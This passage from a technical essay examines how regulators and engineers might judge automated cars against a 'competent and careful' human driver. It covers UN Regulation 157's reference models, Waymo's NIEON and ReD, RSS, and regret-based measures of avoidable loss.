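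The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but does not choose among the six standards. As passed in 2024, its requirements for high-risk systems were to take effect in August 2026 for stand-alone uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle approval law.

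The new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are "entitled to expect". The word "entitled" means that a court does not have to adopt the expectations of people who think a careful driver avoids every collision.

### The dispute over the human standard

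Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, want the law to hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human driver. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), they propose comparing the car's conduct in each crash with what an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have done. The manufacturer would be liable if the car did less to reduce the risk. One advantage is that an injured person could point to bad driving without paying experts to find the fault in the software.

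Others want a higher standard for machines, or would judge them only by their results across many journeys. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) includes both views in its summary of 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Some respondents argued that matching a careful human is too low a standard because machines can take in more information and use it faster. Others thought humans are still better at picking up clues from context and handling new situations.

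Both could be true of the same machine. Suppose school has just finished, and a scooter and some bags are lying beside a row of parked cars. A careful human driver slows from 30 to 20 mph. The machine doesn't recognise these signs that children may be nearby and continues at 30. A child then runs out 15 metres ahead. The human driver needs 1.6 seconds to react, which, according to the responses, courts consider reasonable. The machine needs 0.4 seconds, and both brake at 7 metres per second squared. All the figures except the 1.6 seconds are invented.

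| Driver | Speed before braking | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human who does not slow | 30 mph | 34 m | 30 mph |
| Careful human | 20 mph | 20 m | 19 mph |
| Machine | 30 mph | 18 m | 15 mph |
| Machine that also slows | 20 mph | 9 m | Stops in time |

The machine drove badly by the standard of a human duty of care, because a careful driver would have slowed. Its manufacturer could reply that the careful driver would have hit the child harder, but that depends on the driver's assumed reaction time. A driver who has noticed the scooter may be ready to brake, and one who reacts in 1 second would stop about a third of a metre short of the child. An assessor who compares only impact speeds could therefore clear or blame the machine by changing the assumed reaction time.

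A machine can also meet the human standard while reacting more slowly than it needs to. Uber's car in Tempe delayed emergency braking for one second. With the same delay, this machine would still react within 1.4 seconds and pass a test set at 1.6 seconds, even though the delay would be easy to avoid.

A higher standard would catch that delay. It also has some support in American negligence law, which takes a person's superior skill into account when judging their conduct. The machine would then be compared with one that also slows, and the collision would count as avoidable if the sensors had recorded the scooter. But if regulators required every machine to meet this standard before allowing it on the road, they might keep out one that was already safer than most drivers. Tying the standard to each machine's own abilities would also mean that a manufacturer could lower it by fitting fewer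 sensors. Basing the standard for reactions on the best comparable system would remove that incentive.

It seems best to require a system to at least match a careful human in each part of driving, so that quick braking can't make up for failing to slow near a school. Assessors can require more where machines are better than people.

Judging a machine only by population results would avoid comparisons with imaginary drivers and count the injuries that people actually suffer, but a good total can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that over the same distance human drivers have 80 crashes in which quick reactions matter most and 20 in which understanding the context matters most, while the machine has 20 of the first kind and 40 of the second. The machine has 40 percent fewer crashes overall but twice as many of the second kind, and children near schools may be the victims of most of those.

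Koopman and Widen object to relying on totals partly because such a shift can put more risk on vulnerable people. The British draft tries to prevent this with a principle against any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users. Under that principle, the manufacturer would have to address the 20 extra crashes even though its total number of crashes had fallen by 40.

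## Turning a competent driver into a model that can be computed

Before an authority can compare an automated car with a "competent and careful" driver, engineers have to decide when that driver notices a hazard, how long the driver takes to respond, and how hard the driver then brakes or steers. These choices define a reference driver model, a mathematical model of a human driver that engineers simulate in the same situation as the automated car. If the model avoids a collision that the car did not, the car has not met the standard. The values engineers choose for the model therefore affect how strict the standard is.

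### The two models in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157*, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rules for automated lane keeping, contains two reference driver models. Either can help determine which collisions a competent and careful human could have prevented, and the automated car must avoid those. The models cover three motorway conflicts: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. Both represent a driver who can brake but not steer.

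The regulation calls one of them "performance model 1". "Fixed-delay model" is a more descriptive name, because its simulated driver always takes the same time to respond. In a cut-in it works as follows:

1. The car in the next lane can wander up to 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane without any response.
2. Once it has gone further than that, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
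3. The driver needs another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. The driver then brakes if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is under 2 seconds. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop.

The table applies the model to an invented example. The automated car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), and a car 24 metres ahead in the next lane is travelling at 12. Both cars are 1.8 metres wide and in the middle of lanes 3.5 metres wide. The slower car then starts to move sideways at 1 metre per second.

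| Seconds | Gap (m) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | The other car starts to move sideways |
| 0.38 | 21.0 | It leaves the wandering zone |
| 0.78 | 17.8 | The simulated driver has perceived the risk |
| 0.85 | 17.2 | The other car reaches the lane line |
| 1.53 | 11.8 | Braking begins, with 1.5 seconds to collision |
| 1.70 | 10.4 | The other car enters the automated car's path |
| 2.88 | 5.3 | The speeds match and the gap stops shrinking |

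The model avoids this collision, so the automated car must avoid it too. Once it brakes, the model needs 6.5 metres to lose the extra 8 metres per second. If the gap had started at less than 18.7 metres, the model would have crashed, and an assessor using it would class the collision as unpreventable. A driver who braked half a second sooner could have avoided a collision with a starting gap as small as 14.7 metres. For starting gaps between 14.7 and 18.7 metres, the assessor's classification therefore depends on half a second of assumed reaction time.

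The delay also stays the same however sharply the other car swerves. If that car moved sideways at 2 metres per second, it would already have been in the automated car's path for about half a second when the model began to brake. A person would probably respond faster to such an abrupt move.

The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where the other car is going. It checks whether that car, at its present sideways speed, would reach the automated car's path before the automated car had gone past. If so, it compares the gap with two distances, in metres:

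safe distance = 0.75*v* + *v*²/(2 × 4) − *u*²/(2 × 7) + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75*v* + *v*²/(2 × 6) − *u*²/(2 × 7)

Here *v* is the automated car's speed, *u* is the other car's, and 0.75 is the reaction time in seconds. The safe distance allows the automated car to brake comfortably, at 4 metres per second squared, if the other car brakes at 7. The unsafe distance requires it to brake harder, at 6. The model subtracts a margin of 2 metres from the gap, then does not brake if the result is above the safe distance, and brakes at 4 if it is below the unsafe one. Between the two distances, the braking increases steadily as the gap shrinks. A separate check for an imminent collision can raise the braking to 6.

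In the example, the safe distance is 57 metres and the unsafe distance is 38, so the Fuzzy Safety Model applies full comfortable braking at a gap of 24 metres. It starts to brake after 0.75 seconds, while the other car is still in its own lane, and the speeds match when the cars are still almost 9 metres apart. But it is easy to trigger. If both cars are 4.5 metres long, a sideways drift of just over 0.4 metres per second would make it brake, even if the other car then straightened up and stayed in its lane.

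### Testing the UN models against people

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, checked both models against real drivers. They used 38 near-crashes from a study that had recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers on public roads. In each one, another car cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers replaced the volunteer's braking with a constant speed and let one of the models decide when to brake. The other car kept to its recorded path. If the volunteer's car did not brake at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

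| | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, without a crash | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The fixed-delay model crashed in three events that ordinary drivers had survived, and in all three the other car was moving sideways relatively fast. People seem to respond to more than a car's position in its lane. In 63 percent of the events, the human driver braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, compared with 35 percent for the fixed-delay model. The Fuzzy Safety Model did so in 71 percent, but it braked more than 2 seconds before the human in five events, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. When Mattas and colleagues ran the model on ordinary German motorway traffic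 in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), it also often braked for cars that never crossed the lane line.

The sample was small and covered only cut-ins. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, compared with about a third of American licence holders, and younger drivers tend to spot hazards more slowly. Other choices favoured the humans, because the sample left out distracted drivers and drivers who steered away, and included only events in which the human had avoided a crash. The three crashes show that the fixed-delay model can class a collision as unpreventable when a real person prevented it. They do not show that the model is worse than an average driver, because a model could do worse than the people in such a sample and still avoid some of the crashes that people have.

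The half-second difference may also be slightly too large. The researchers counted a human response as starting when the car's deceleration reached 0.2 metres per second squared, which a driver can cause just by lifting a foot off the accelerator before braking, a step the models don't have.

The fixed-delay model can set too lenient a standard, since an automated car could match it and still crash where an attentive person would not. The Fuzzy Safety Model can set too strict a standard. It may avoid a crash only because it braked a few seconds earlier at a slight drift that even a careful person might have ignored, and an assessor would then blame the automated car for a collision that no human would have prevented. For the people in the other car, too strict a standard is better than too lenient a one, though a car that brakes at every drift annoys its passengers and may surprise the driver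 behind. Because the regulation allows either model to be used as guidance, an authority should ask for the results of both and look closely at any collision for which the results differ.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, built a model of a reference driver whose response time varies with the situation. It calls the model NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Engström, Liu and colleagues described the model's response timing in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2024).

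Researchers can time a laboratory reaction from the moment a light comes on, but on the road, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains, there is often no clear moment to measure from. Suppose a car is approaching a red light on a side road. At first its speed is not worrying, because it still has room to stop. Then it fails to slow, and with every metre it becomes less likely to stop. NIEON measures reaction time from the point when the evidence first conflicts with what a driver would expect. The simulated driver responds once enough of that evidence has accumulated.

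The time between the start and the end of the surprising development is the ramp-up time. Waymo's researchers fitted a straight line to the responses of real drivers who had their eyes on the road:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

If the intercept were 0.4 seconds and the slope 0.8 (both invented values), a driver would respond in 0.6 seconds to a child who dashes out with a ramp-up time of 0.25 seconds, and in 2 seconds to a car whose intentions become clear over 2 seconds. The second response takes longer because the driver has little to respond to for most of that time, not because the driver is less alert.

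*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo uses NIEON as the pass mark in its collision avoidance tests. Waymo adjusts how strict the tests are by changing the intercept. A lower intercept makes the reference driver respond faster in every situation, much like choosing a driver from a higher percentile of the population. Waymo uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles because the injuries are likely to be worse.

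Before Waymo started driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it ran its software and NIEON through more than 13,000 simulated scenarios, almost half of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The simulator slowed each part of the software to the 95th percentile of its computing time on the road, so that faster computing would not give the simulated car an advantage. Engineers sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other road user. In each group, the software had to have no more collisions than NIEON and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury, and Waymo reported that it met both requirements.

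The groups prevent good results with cars from hiding bad results with pedestrians, but the software can still do worse than NIEON in an individual scenario. Kusano and colleagues defend this by arguing that NIEON has an unfair advantage. The simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best, while a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcomes. This gives NIEON some of the foresight of the clairvoyant benchmark. Unlike any real driver, it is also never distracted. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake.

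These features make NIEON a demanding comparison once a conflict has begun. But Waymo built the car and also chose the intercepts, groups and scenarios used in the comparison. The scenarios were incomplete at first. When engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions derived from road tests, a quarter involved situations that the collection did not cover, so they added scenarios for them. An outside assessor would need the intercepts, and would want to see how lowering them by a tenth of a second changed the result.

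### Simulating how a driver decides

NIEON's timing formula predicts when a driver responds, but a separate part of the model has to supply the manoeuvre. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) simulates the whole process, from noticing the danger to correcting the steering. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that explains behaviour as an effort to keep surprise low. In the theory, people expect the outcomes they prefer, so a driver who expects to arrive safely acts to avoid a crash, which would be very surprising.

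The simulated driver repeats a short cycle. It estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how quickly it appears to grow, though it cannot detect very slow growth. It then generates many paths the vehicle might take, giving more weight to those that obey the rules of the road. If its current plan looks likely to end badly, surprise accumulates. When the total reaches a threshold, the driver evaluates a limited number of new plans and picks the one with the best balance of safety, progress, effort and staying in lane.

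In one run, both cars were travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, when the car in front braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake. The first two delays depend on the cars' speeds and the distance between them, whereas the delays in the fixed-delay model are set in advance.

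The researchers compared the model with people in three kinds of conflict:

- When a car in front braked, the model's response times followed the trend in a review of earlier experiments. They were longer when the gap was larger and the danger less urgent.
- When an oncoming car crossed into the driver's lane, people in a British driving simulator usually escaped if it crossed steeply or only slightly, but most collided if it headed straight at them. The model collided in 82 percent of its runs in that last case.
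- When a car turned right at a red light into the driver's lane, the model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a Canadian simulator. Like them, it often collided if the other car had not stopped first.

The researchers had adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two conflicts but changed nothing for the red light, so the match there is the most impressive. The evidence still covers only one other vehicle at a time, and the human comparison at the red light had only 26 responses for each version. The model also varied less than people did, and it steered at least half a second too late when the oncoming car crossed only slightly.

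A model that matches human behaviour well also reproduces human failures. Schumann and colleagues removed parts of the model one at a time to see which mattered. Without the expectation that other drivers obey the rules, the model avoided nearly every collision at the red light. When it could evaluate ten times as many plans, its collision rate with the car heading straight at it fell from 82 to 52 percent. An assessor who uses the full model as the standard could therefore excuse an automated car for a collision that people have because they trust others to give way or cannot think fast enough, even though a computer need not have these weaknesses.

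But some of the improvements depended on luck. When the researchers removed the model's uncertainty about the oncoming car's path, it swerved early and avoided every collision with that car. They point out that this strategy was better only in hindsight, since the oncoming car could have turned back into its own lane and met the swerving driver there. A benchmark without that uncertainty would therefore reward overconfident driving.

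In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced that it assesses its cars with the active-inference model, which it calls ReD, short for "reference driver". Applying NIEON to some scenarios takes expert judgement, while ReD runs without human annotation. Waymo can therefore apply ReD to thousands of scenarios and has less room to adjust each one. It has also released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can test the model on conflicts that Waymo did not choose.

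### Rules in place of a simulated person

Some comparators do not imitate people at all. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which the driving technology company Mobileye published in 2017, states what a driver has to do to avoid blame. Its best-known rule sets the smallest safe distance behind another car:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

The rear car is travelling at speed *v* and the front car at *u*. The formula assumes the worst case within stated limits, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at *B*, and the rear car accelerates at *a* throughout its response time *ρ* before braking at *b*, the least braking that the rule allows. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

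With both cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of 0.75 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 7, the rear car needs a gap of about 45 metres. A rear car that closes the gap to 30 metres has broken the rule even if no collision follows. If another car cuts in 30 metres ahead, the driver who cut in created the danger, and the rear car must brake at 4 or more until the gap is safe again.

An assessor can check such a rule from recorded positions and speeds, without any theory of perception. The rule also applies before anything has gone wrong, unlike a model that applies only after something unexpected happens. But the safe distance depends on the limits the rule assumes. If the front car might brake at 9 m/s² instead of 7 m/s², the distance rises from 45 to 51 metres. Very cautious limits would require gaps that other drivers would constantly move into.

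The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022 by a professional body for engineers, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how fast they might travel, how hard they might brake and how long they might take to respond. The manufacturer or regulator has to choose the values, so two companies can both follow the standard while one assumes that a pedestrian near a school walks and the other that a child runs. An auditor can still use the list to see which numbers to ask for.

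*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises both RSS and the UN's fixed-delay model for being rule-based and handling only one to three road users at a time. It proposes learning a reference driver from large amounts of recorded human driving. Such a model could handle busier streets, but Schumann and colleagues note that emergencies are rare in the recordings, so learned models in general have the least data on the situations that matter most. An assessor would also find it harder to see why a learned driver braked when it did than to check a formula.

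### Caution before a conflict

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which tests Waymo's software against NIEON in reconstructed fatal crashes, distinguishes the ability to stay out of conflicts from the ability to avoid a collision once a conflict has begun. NIEON measures only the second. It takes over at the speed and position the automated car had already chosen, so it cannot show that the car should have slowed down beforehand.

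In the school example from the previous section, NIEON would start at the machine's 30 mph instead of the careful driver's 20, and the machine would probably outperform it. The same limitation matters for Waymo's claim that an attentive human would have hit the child in Santa Monica at about 14 mph.

The UN's fixed-delay model has this weakness as well, because the modelled driver does not begin to react until another car leaves its wandering zone. The Fuzzy Safety Model rewards keeping a longer gap, but only from vehicles already in view. RSS includes a general duty to take care where visibility is limited, and an assessor can make that duty precise by assuming how fast a hidden person might emerge. The duty then depends on the assumed speed and is weak evidence of how careful drivers actually behave.

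Active inference is one way to model that behaviour. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, by Engström, Wei and colleagues, applies it to drivers who have to manage uncertainty, for example when something blocks their view. The simulated driver gives some weight to actions that will provide useful information, so it can favour slowing down or moving over before any hazard appears. This weight is similar to the value of a better view calculated earlier for the parked van.

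ReD contains the same mechanism, and Waymo says ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. The three published comparisons with people do not test this ability well, because in each one another vehicle was already braking, swerving or turning. Removing the preference for information barely changed what the simulated driver did in these comparisons, but Schumann and colleagues found that the preference did matter in an additional simulation with a restricted view. To use ReD as a standard of caution, assessors would need to compare its speed past parked vans and schools with the speeds careful drivers choose there.

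A reference driver that chooses its own speed also complicates the replay of a crash. Over the last 50 metres, a driver at 20 mph arrives almost 2 seconds later than one at 30 mph. A child running at 3 metres per second could cross the lane in that time, so the slower driver might avoid the child simply by arriving later. If the child set off 2 seconds later, the slower driver might be the one who has to avoid a collision. Assessors can remove this element of chance by replaying the scene with the child setting off at many different moments and comparing the average harm.

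## Measuring the gap between actual and best possible performance

Comparing a system with a reference driver does not show how much better the system could have done. To measure this, an assessor can subtract the lowest loss anyone could have achieved in the same situations from the system's loss, then determine how much of the difference the system could have avoided.

### Regret and its parts

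A system's regret is its expected loss minus that of the clairvoyant benchmark. To see what regret consists of, suppose that in the parked-van example, parents are dropping children off at a school on 10 percent of the streets where the car passes a van, and the car's cameras record this cue. The chance that a child steps out is 0.0091 with the cue and 0.0001 without it, so the average is still 1 in 1,000.

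With the cue, the expected loss is 18.2 units if the car keeps its speed and 1.91 if it slows. Without the cue, the figures are 0.2 and 1.01. The best policy that uses the cue is therefore to slow only when the cue is present.

| When the car slows | Expected loss per pass | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only when a child is about to step out (clairvoyant) | 0.101 | 0 |
| Only on the cue (best informed policy) | 0.371 | 0.270 |
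| Always | 1.1 | 0.999 |
| Never | 2.0 | 1.899 |

The regret of the car that never slows has three parts:

- Missing information accounts for 0.270, the difference between the best informed policy and the clairvoyant. No car with only this information could have avoided it.
- Unused information accounts for 0.729. A car that ignores the cue can do no better than always slow, at a loss of 1.1, while a car that uses the cue can get down to 0.371.
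- Poor choice accounts for 0.900. Even a car that knows only the average chance of 1 in 1,000 should slow, which would cut its loss from 2.0 to 1.1.

The last two parts make up the avoidable loss, which is 1.629. In symbols,

regret = (*I* − *C*) + (*U* − *I*) + (*A* − *U*),

where *C* is the clairvoyant's expected loss, *I* that of the best informed policy, *U* the lowest loss possible with only the information the system used, and *A* the system's actual expected loss.

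The word "regret" can cause confusion. Statisticians call the expected loss from missing information the expected value of perfect information, and *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026) notes that machine-learning researchers call the same quantity regret. A manufacturer could therefore report a regret of 0.270 for a car that made the best possible decisions with the information it had.

The computer may have been unable to use some of the unused information. Suppose the best program it can run recognises the school drop-off in time on only 80 percent of the streets that have one, and so loses 0.697 per pass. Of the 0.729 lost by not using the cue, a better program could remove 0.403, and only a faster computer could remove the other 0.326. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, a car that lost 0.697 would be bounded-optimal.

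If the best program recognised only half of the drop-offs, the cue would not change what the car should do. The chance on the remaining streets would be about 1 in 1,740, just above the threshold of 1 in 1,900, so the car should still slow everywhere.

### When nobody can compute the best informed policy

On a real street, the best policy given the available information is usually too hard to compute, although engineers can get close to it for collision avoidance between aircraft. The clairvoyant's loss is easier to compute, because an agent that knows the future has no uncertainty to plan for. An assessor can therefore use regret, the agent's loss minus the clairvoyant's, as an upper limit on avoidable loss. For the car that never slows, the limit of 1.899 is fairly close to the true avoidable loss of 1.629, while the car that slows only on the cue has a limit of 0.270 but no avoidable loss.

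*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) reviews a way to tighten such limits. The analyst adds a penalty to the clairvoyant's loss for using future information, and sets it so that it would average zero for an agent without foresight. In the van example, an ideal penalty would raise the clairvoyant's loss from 0.101 to 0.371, and the limit would then equal the avoidable loss. Finding a good penalty requires a reasonable estimate of how much the future is worth in each state, so the method only partly solves the problem.

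Calculating regret for single events is useful for searching through records. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) compares each action a robot took with the action that would have been best given what the people around it then did. The same difference in reward can be more serious in one setting than in another, and for one pair of decisions the usual calculation could not identify the worse one. A version that compares each decision with the range of behaviour in its own setting scored the two decisions 0.56 and 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

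Ranking events by regret helps investigators decide which to examine, but high regret doesn't mean the decision was wrong. If a child steps out on a street without the cue and the car hits the child at full speed, the regret for that event is 1,899 units. The event would be near the top of any such ranking, even though keeping speed was the right decision given those odds.

### Losses over a whole journey

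Driving consists of many decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose measures for this case. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, using rewards. For each action, they define the rational value loss as

*Q*(*s*, *a*°) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards, *a* is the action the agent took, and *a*° is the best one. Adding up the expected losses over a trajectory gives the expected rational value risk. This total equals the agent's whole shortfall against the best policy, because each loss covers only what that one decision gave away.

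Suppose the car keeps its speed past a van during a school drop-off. The loss for that decision is 18.2 − 1.91 = 16.29 units. Suppose also that if a child then steps out, the car brakes late, and this second decision has a loss of 300 units of additional harm. A child steps out in only 0.91 percent of passes, so late braking adds 2.73 units to the expected total. Most of the expected shortfall comes from the earlier decision not to slow, which an investigator who looked only at the last second would miss.

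The agent's risk in deployment is hard to observe, so Qian and colleagues also define its average risk over training. They call the difference between the two the rational risk gap and split it into two parts. The extrinsic gap comes from differences between the training and deployment environments, and the intrinsic gap comes from the learning algorithm and its limited experience.

They prove that the extrinsic gap is at most

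*L*<sub>s</sub>*H* × *W*<sub>start</sub> + *H*²*L*<sub>s</sub>(*L*<sub>p</sub> + 1) × *W*<sub>moves</sub>.

*H* is the number of steps. *W*<sub>start</sub> and *W*<sub>moves</sub> are Wasserstein distances, which measure how far one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into another. *W*<sub>start</sub> compares the starting situations in training and deployment, and *W*<sub>moves</sub> compares the results of the same actions in each. The constant *L*<sub>s</sub> limits how sharply values differ between similar states, and *L*<sub>p</sub> limits how strongly changed dynamics alter the states the agent reaches. Because of the *H*², doubling the number of steps quadruples the possible effect of differences between how the simulator and the real world respond.

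With probability 1 − δ, the intrinsic gap is at most

*L*<sub>Π</sub>*H*√(2 ln *k*) + 2Σ*R*<sub>h</sub> + 3*H*²√(ln(4*H*/δ)/2*T*).

The first term depends on the number of available actions, *k*, and on how much changing the policy affects which states the agent encounters. In the second term, *R*<sub>h</sub> is the Rademacher complexity at each step, which measures how well the possible value functions could fit random noise. Only the third term is certain to shrink as the number of training episodes, *T*, grows. With 100 steps, 5,000 episodes and 95 percent confidence, that term alone is about 900, while the largest possible gap is 5,050. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying what makes the gap grow than for providing a guarantee for any particular system.

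Qian and colleagues tested these ideas in two small simulated worlds. In Taxi, which has 500 states, the agent must pick up a passenger on a grid and deliver them. In Cliff Walking, which has 48 states, it must cross a grid without falling off an edge. The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. The environment replaced 10 percent of the agent's actions with random ones during training and none in deployment. Some versions used ℓ2 regularisation, which discourages large network weights. The table gives averages over five runs.

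| Version | Taxi: gap | Taxi: reward | Cliff Walking: gap | Cliff Walking: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 35.34 | −42.84 | 206.67 | −96.34 |
| ℓ2 strength 0.001 | 15.07 | −16.16 | 150.13 | −43.24 |
| ℓ2 strength 0.000001 | 19.31 | −15.02 | 206.66 | −41.84 |

Regularisation usually reduced the gap, and so did varying the environment during training. The gap grew as the share of random actions in training rose towards 70 percent. These results agree with the theory, but the runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22.91 for the unregularised Taxi figure.

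The gap measures how much an agent's shortfall differs between training and deployment, so an agent that performs equally badly in both has a gap of zero. In Cliff Walking, regularisation at a strength of 0.000001 more than halved the agent's losses but left the gap unchanged. An auditor should therefore ask for the expected rational value risk itself.

Even that total can mislead when failure ends an episode early. Qian and colleagues observed that early in training, Cliff Walking agents often fell off the edge at once, which ended the episode and kept the measured risk and the gap small. Agents that had learned to avoid the edge but not to reach the goal scored worse for a while. If a crash ends a simulated drive, an auditor has to check that the measure penalizes the crash more than a long, slow, safe journey.

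### Losses the agent could not have avoided

Qian and colleagues score actions by the true value function in deployment, which the agent cannot know. Suppose the car moves to a town where the chance of a child on streets without the cue is 0.0006 instead of 0.0001. Slowing on those streets is now better by 0.14 units per pass. If all the car's information supports the lower figure, it will keep its speed and have a rational value loss of 0.14 on each pass, even though it has acted rationally by Russell and Norvig's definition.

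The result also depends on what the assessor counts as part of the state. If the state includes whether a child is behind the van, the standard becomes the clairvoyant benchmark, and even the best informed policy has a loss of 0.270. The same policy has zero loss if the assessor treats the child's appearance as a chance event.

Qian and colleagues give two reasons for this objective view. First, modern systems learn from enormous amounts of data through a mostly opaque process, so examining their capabilities may be intractable. Second, a measure of behaviour is more directly useful for understanding how agents interact with people and affect society. One could add that a purely subjective standard would excuse a car that assigned zero probability to a child stepping into the road.

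An assessor can reject a self-driving car's beliefs without knowing the true value function, by checking what probabilities its information supported. The objective measure combines ignorance with bad reasoning, which call for different remedies. If the car lacks information about a new town, the remedy is to collect local data or keep the car out until someone has, and a better decision rule would not help. Nobody can compute the true value function for a city street. Qian and colleagues could compute it for their worlds only because those worlds were tiny and they knew all the rules.

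The measure is too strict for judging a single decision. It makes more sense before approval, when an authority can ask whether the manufacturer tested in enough different towns.

An earlier proposal has the same weakness to a greater degree. Marwala (2018), in *Can rationality be measured?*, defines rationality as the optimal use of complete information. His score multiplies the accuracy of the agent's model by the ratio of the agent's result to the best possible result. He concludes that the score can be computed only for convex problems, in which a search is guaranteed to find the best solution. Accuracy is also a poor guide when the dangerous event is rare, since a model that always predicts "no child" is right 99.9 percent of the time.

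### Scoring against the information available

The rational-agent benchmark is a fairer standard because it compares people's decisions with the best possible use of the information they saw. Researchers developed it to judge how well people use charts and predictions. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of someone who takes an umbrella after seeing a forecast. The researcher should ask whether taking the umbrella had the higher expected score given the forecast, not whether it rained.

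"Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions" argues that a study can call a decision biased only if a rational agent could have worked out the right answer from the information provided. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported flaws in people's decisions, only 10 met this condition for even one group of participants. Investigators can make the same mistake with a self-driving car if they judge its decisions using a local accident rate that it was never given.

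*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate the benchmark. In its example, someone must decide whether to salt a car park. Leaving it unsalted in a freeze costs 100, and salting it needlessly costs 10. The chance of a freeze averages 8 percent, so without a forecast the best choice is never to salt, at an expected cost of 7.96. A forecast that shows how uncertain the temperature is cuts the expected cost to 5.69 if the person uses it perfectly, so the information is worth 2.27. A forecast that shows only the average temperature is worth nothing, because in this example the average is always 5°C.

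For the van, the corresponding figures are 1.1 without the cue and 0.371 with it, so the cue is worth 0.729. Wu and colleagues use a system's actions to work out how much of this it captured. The assessor groups the events by the action taken, finds the best action for each group, and recalculates the loss. Any loss that remains above the benchmark is belief loss, which comes from failing to tell situations apart. The reduction in loss from changing the actions is optimization loss, which comes from responding badly to differences the system did detect.

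Suppose a programming error makes the car slow everywhere except at school drop-offs. It loses 2.729 units per pass, which is worse than never slowing. But its actions still separate the two kinds of street perfectly, so swapping the two actions would reduce the loss to 0.371. All of the avoidable loss of 2.358 is therefore optimization loss, and engineers should look for the fault in the decision rule instead of the cameras.

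With only two possible actions, this method can put a loss in the wrong category. The car that never slows shows no sign of having detected the cue, so the calculation assigns 0.729 to belief loss. But the software may have recognised the drop-off and estimated the right probability, then given too little weight to a collision. In that case the whole 1.629 comes from poor choice. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such coarse actions reveal little about beliefs. An assessor who has the recorded probabilities can tell which error occurred, which is another reason to require systems to log them.

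Better records would also let evaluators divide the gap more finely. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four places where a decision can lose value, and all four apply to the car. It may start with the wrong estimate of how often children step out, fail to recognise the drop-off, recognise it but raise the probability too little, or estimate the probability correctly and still not slow down.

The benchmark also makes high scores easier to interpret by showing how well people could do without the information. In an earlier study of bus arrival displays, half the decisions people made with one display scored above 95 percent of the optimum. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who never looked at a display could average 92.1, 90.1 and 96.4 percent in the study's three scenarios.

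In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to AI systems and to people working with them. They train one model to predict the outcome from the agent's decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions plus an extra piece of information. If the best actions based on the second model score much higher, the agent did not fully use that information.

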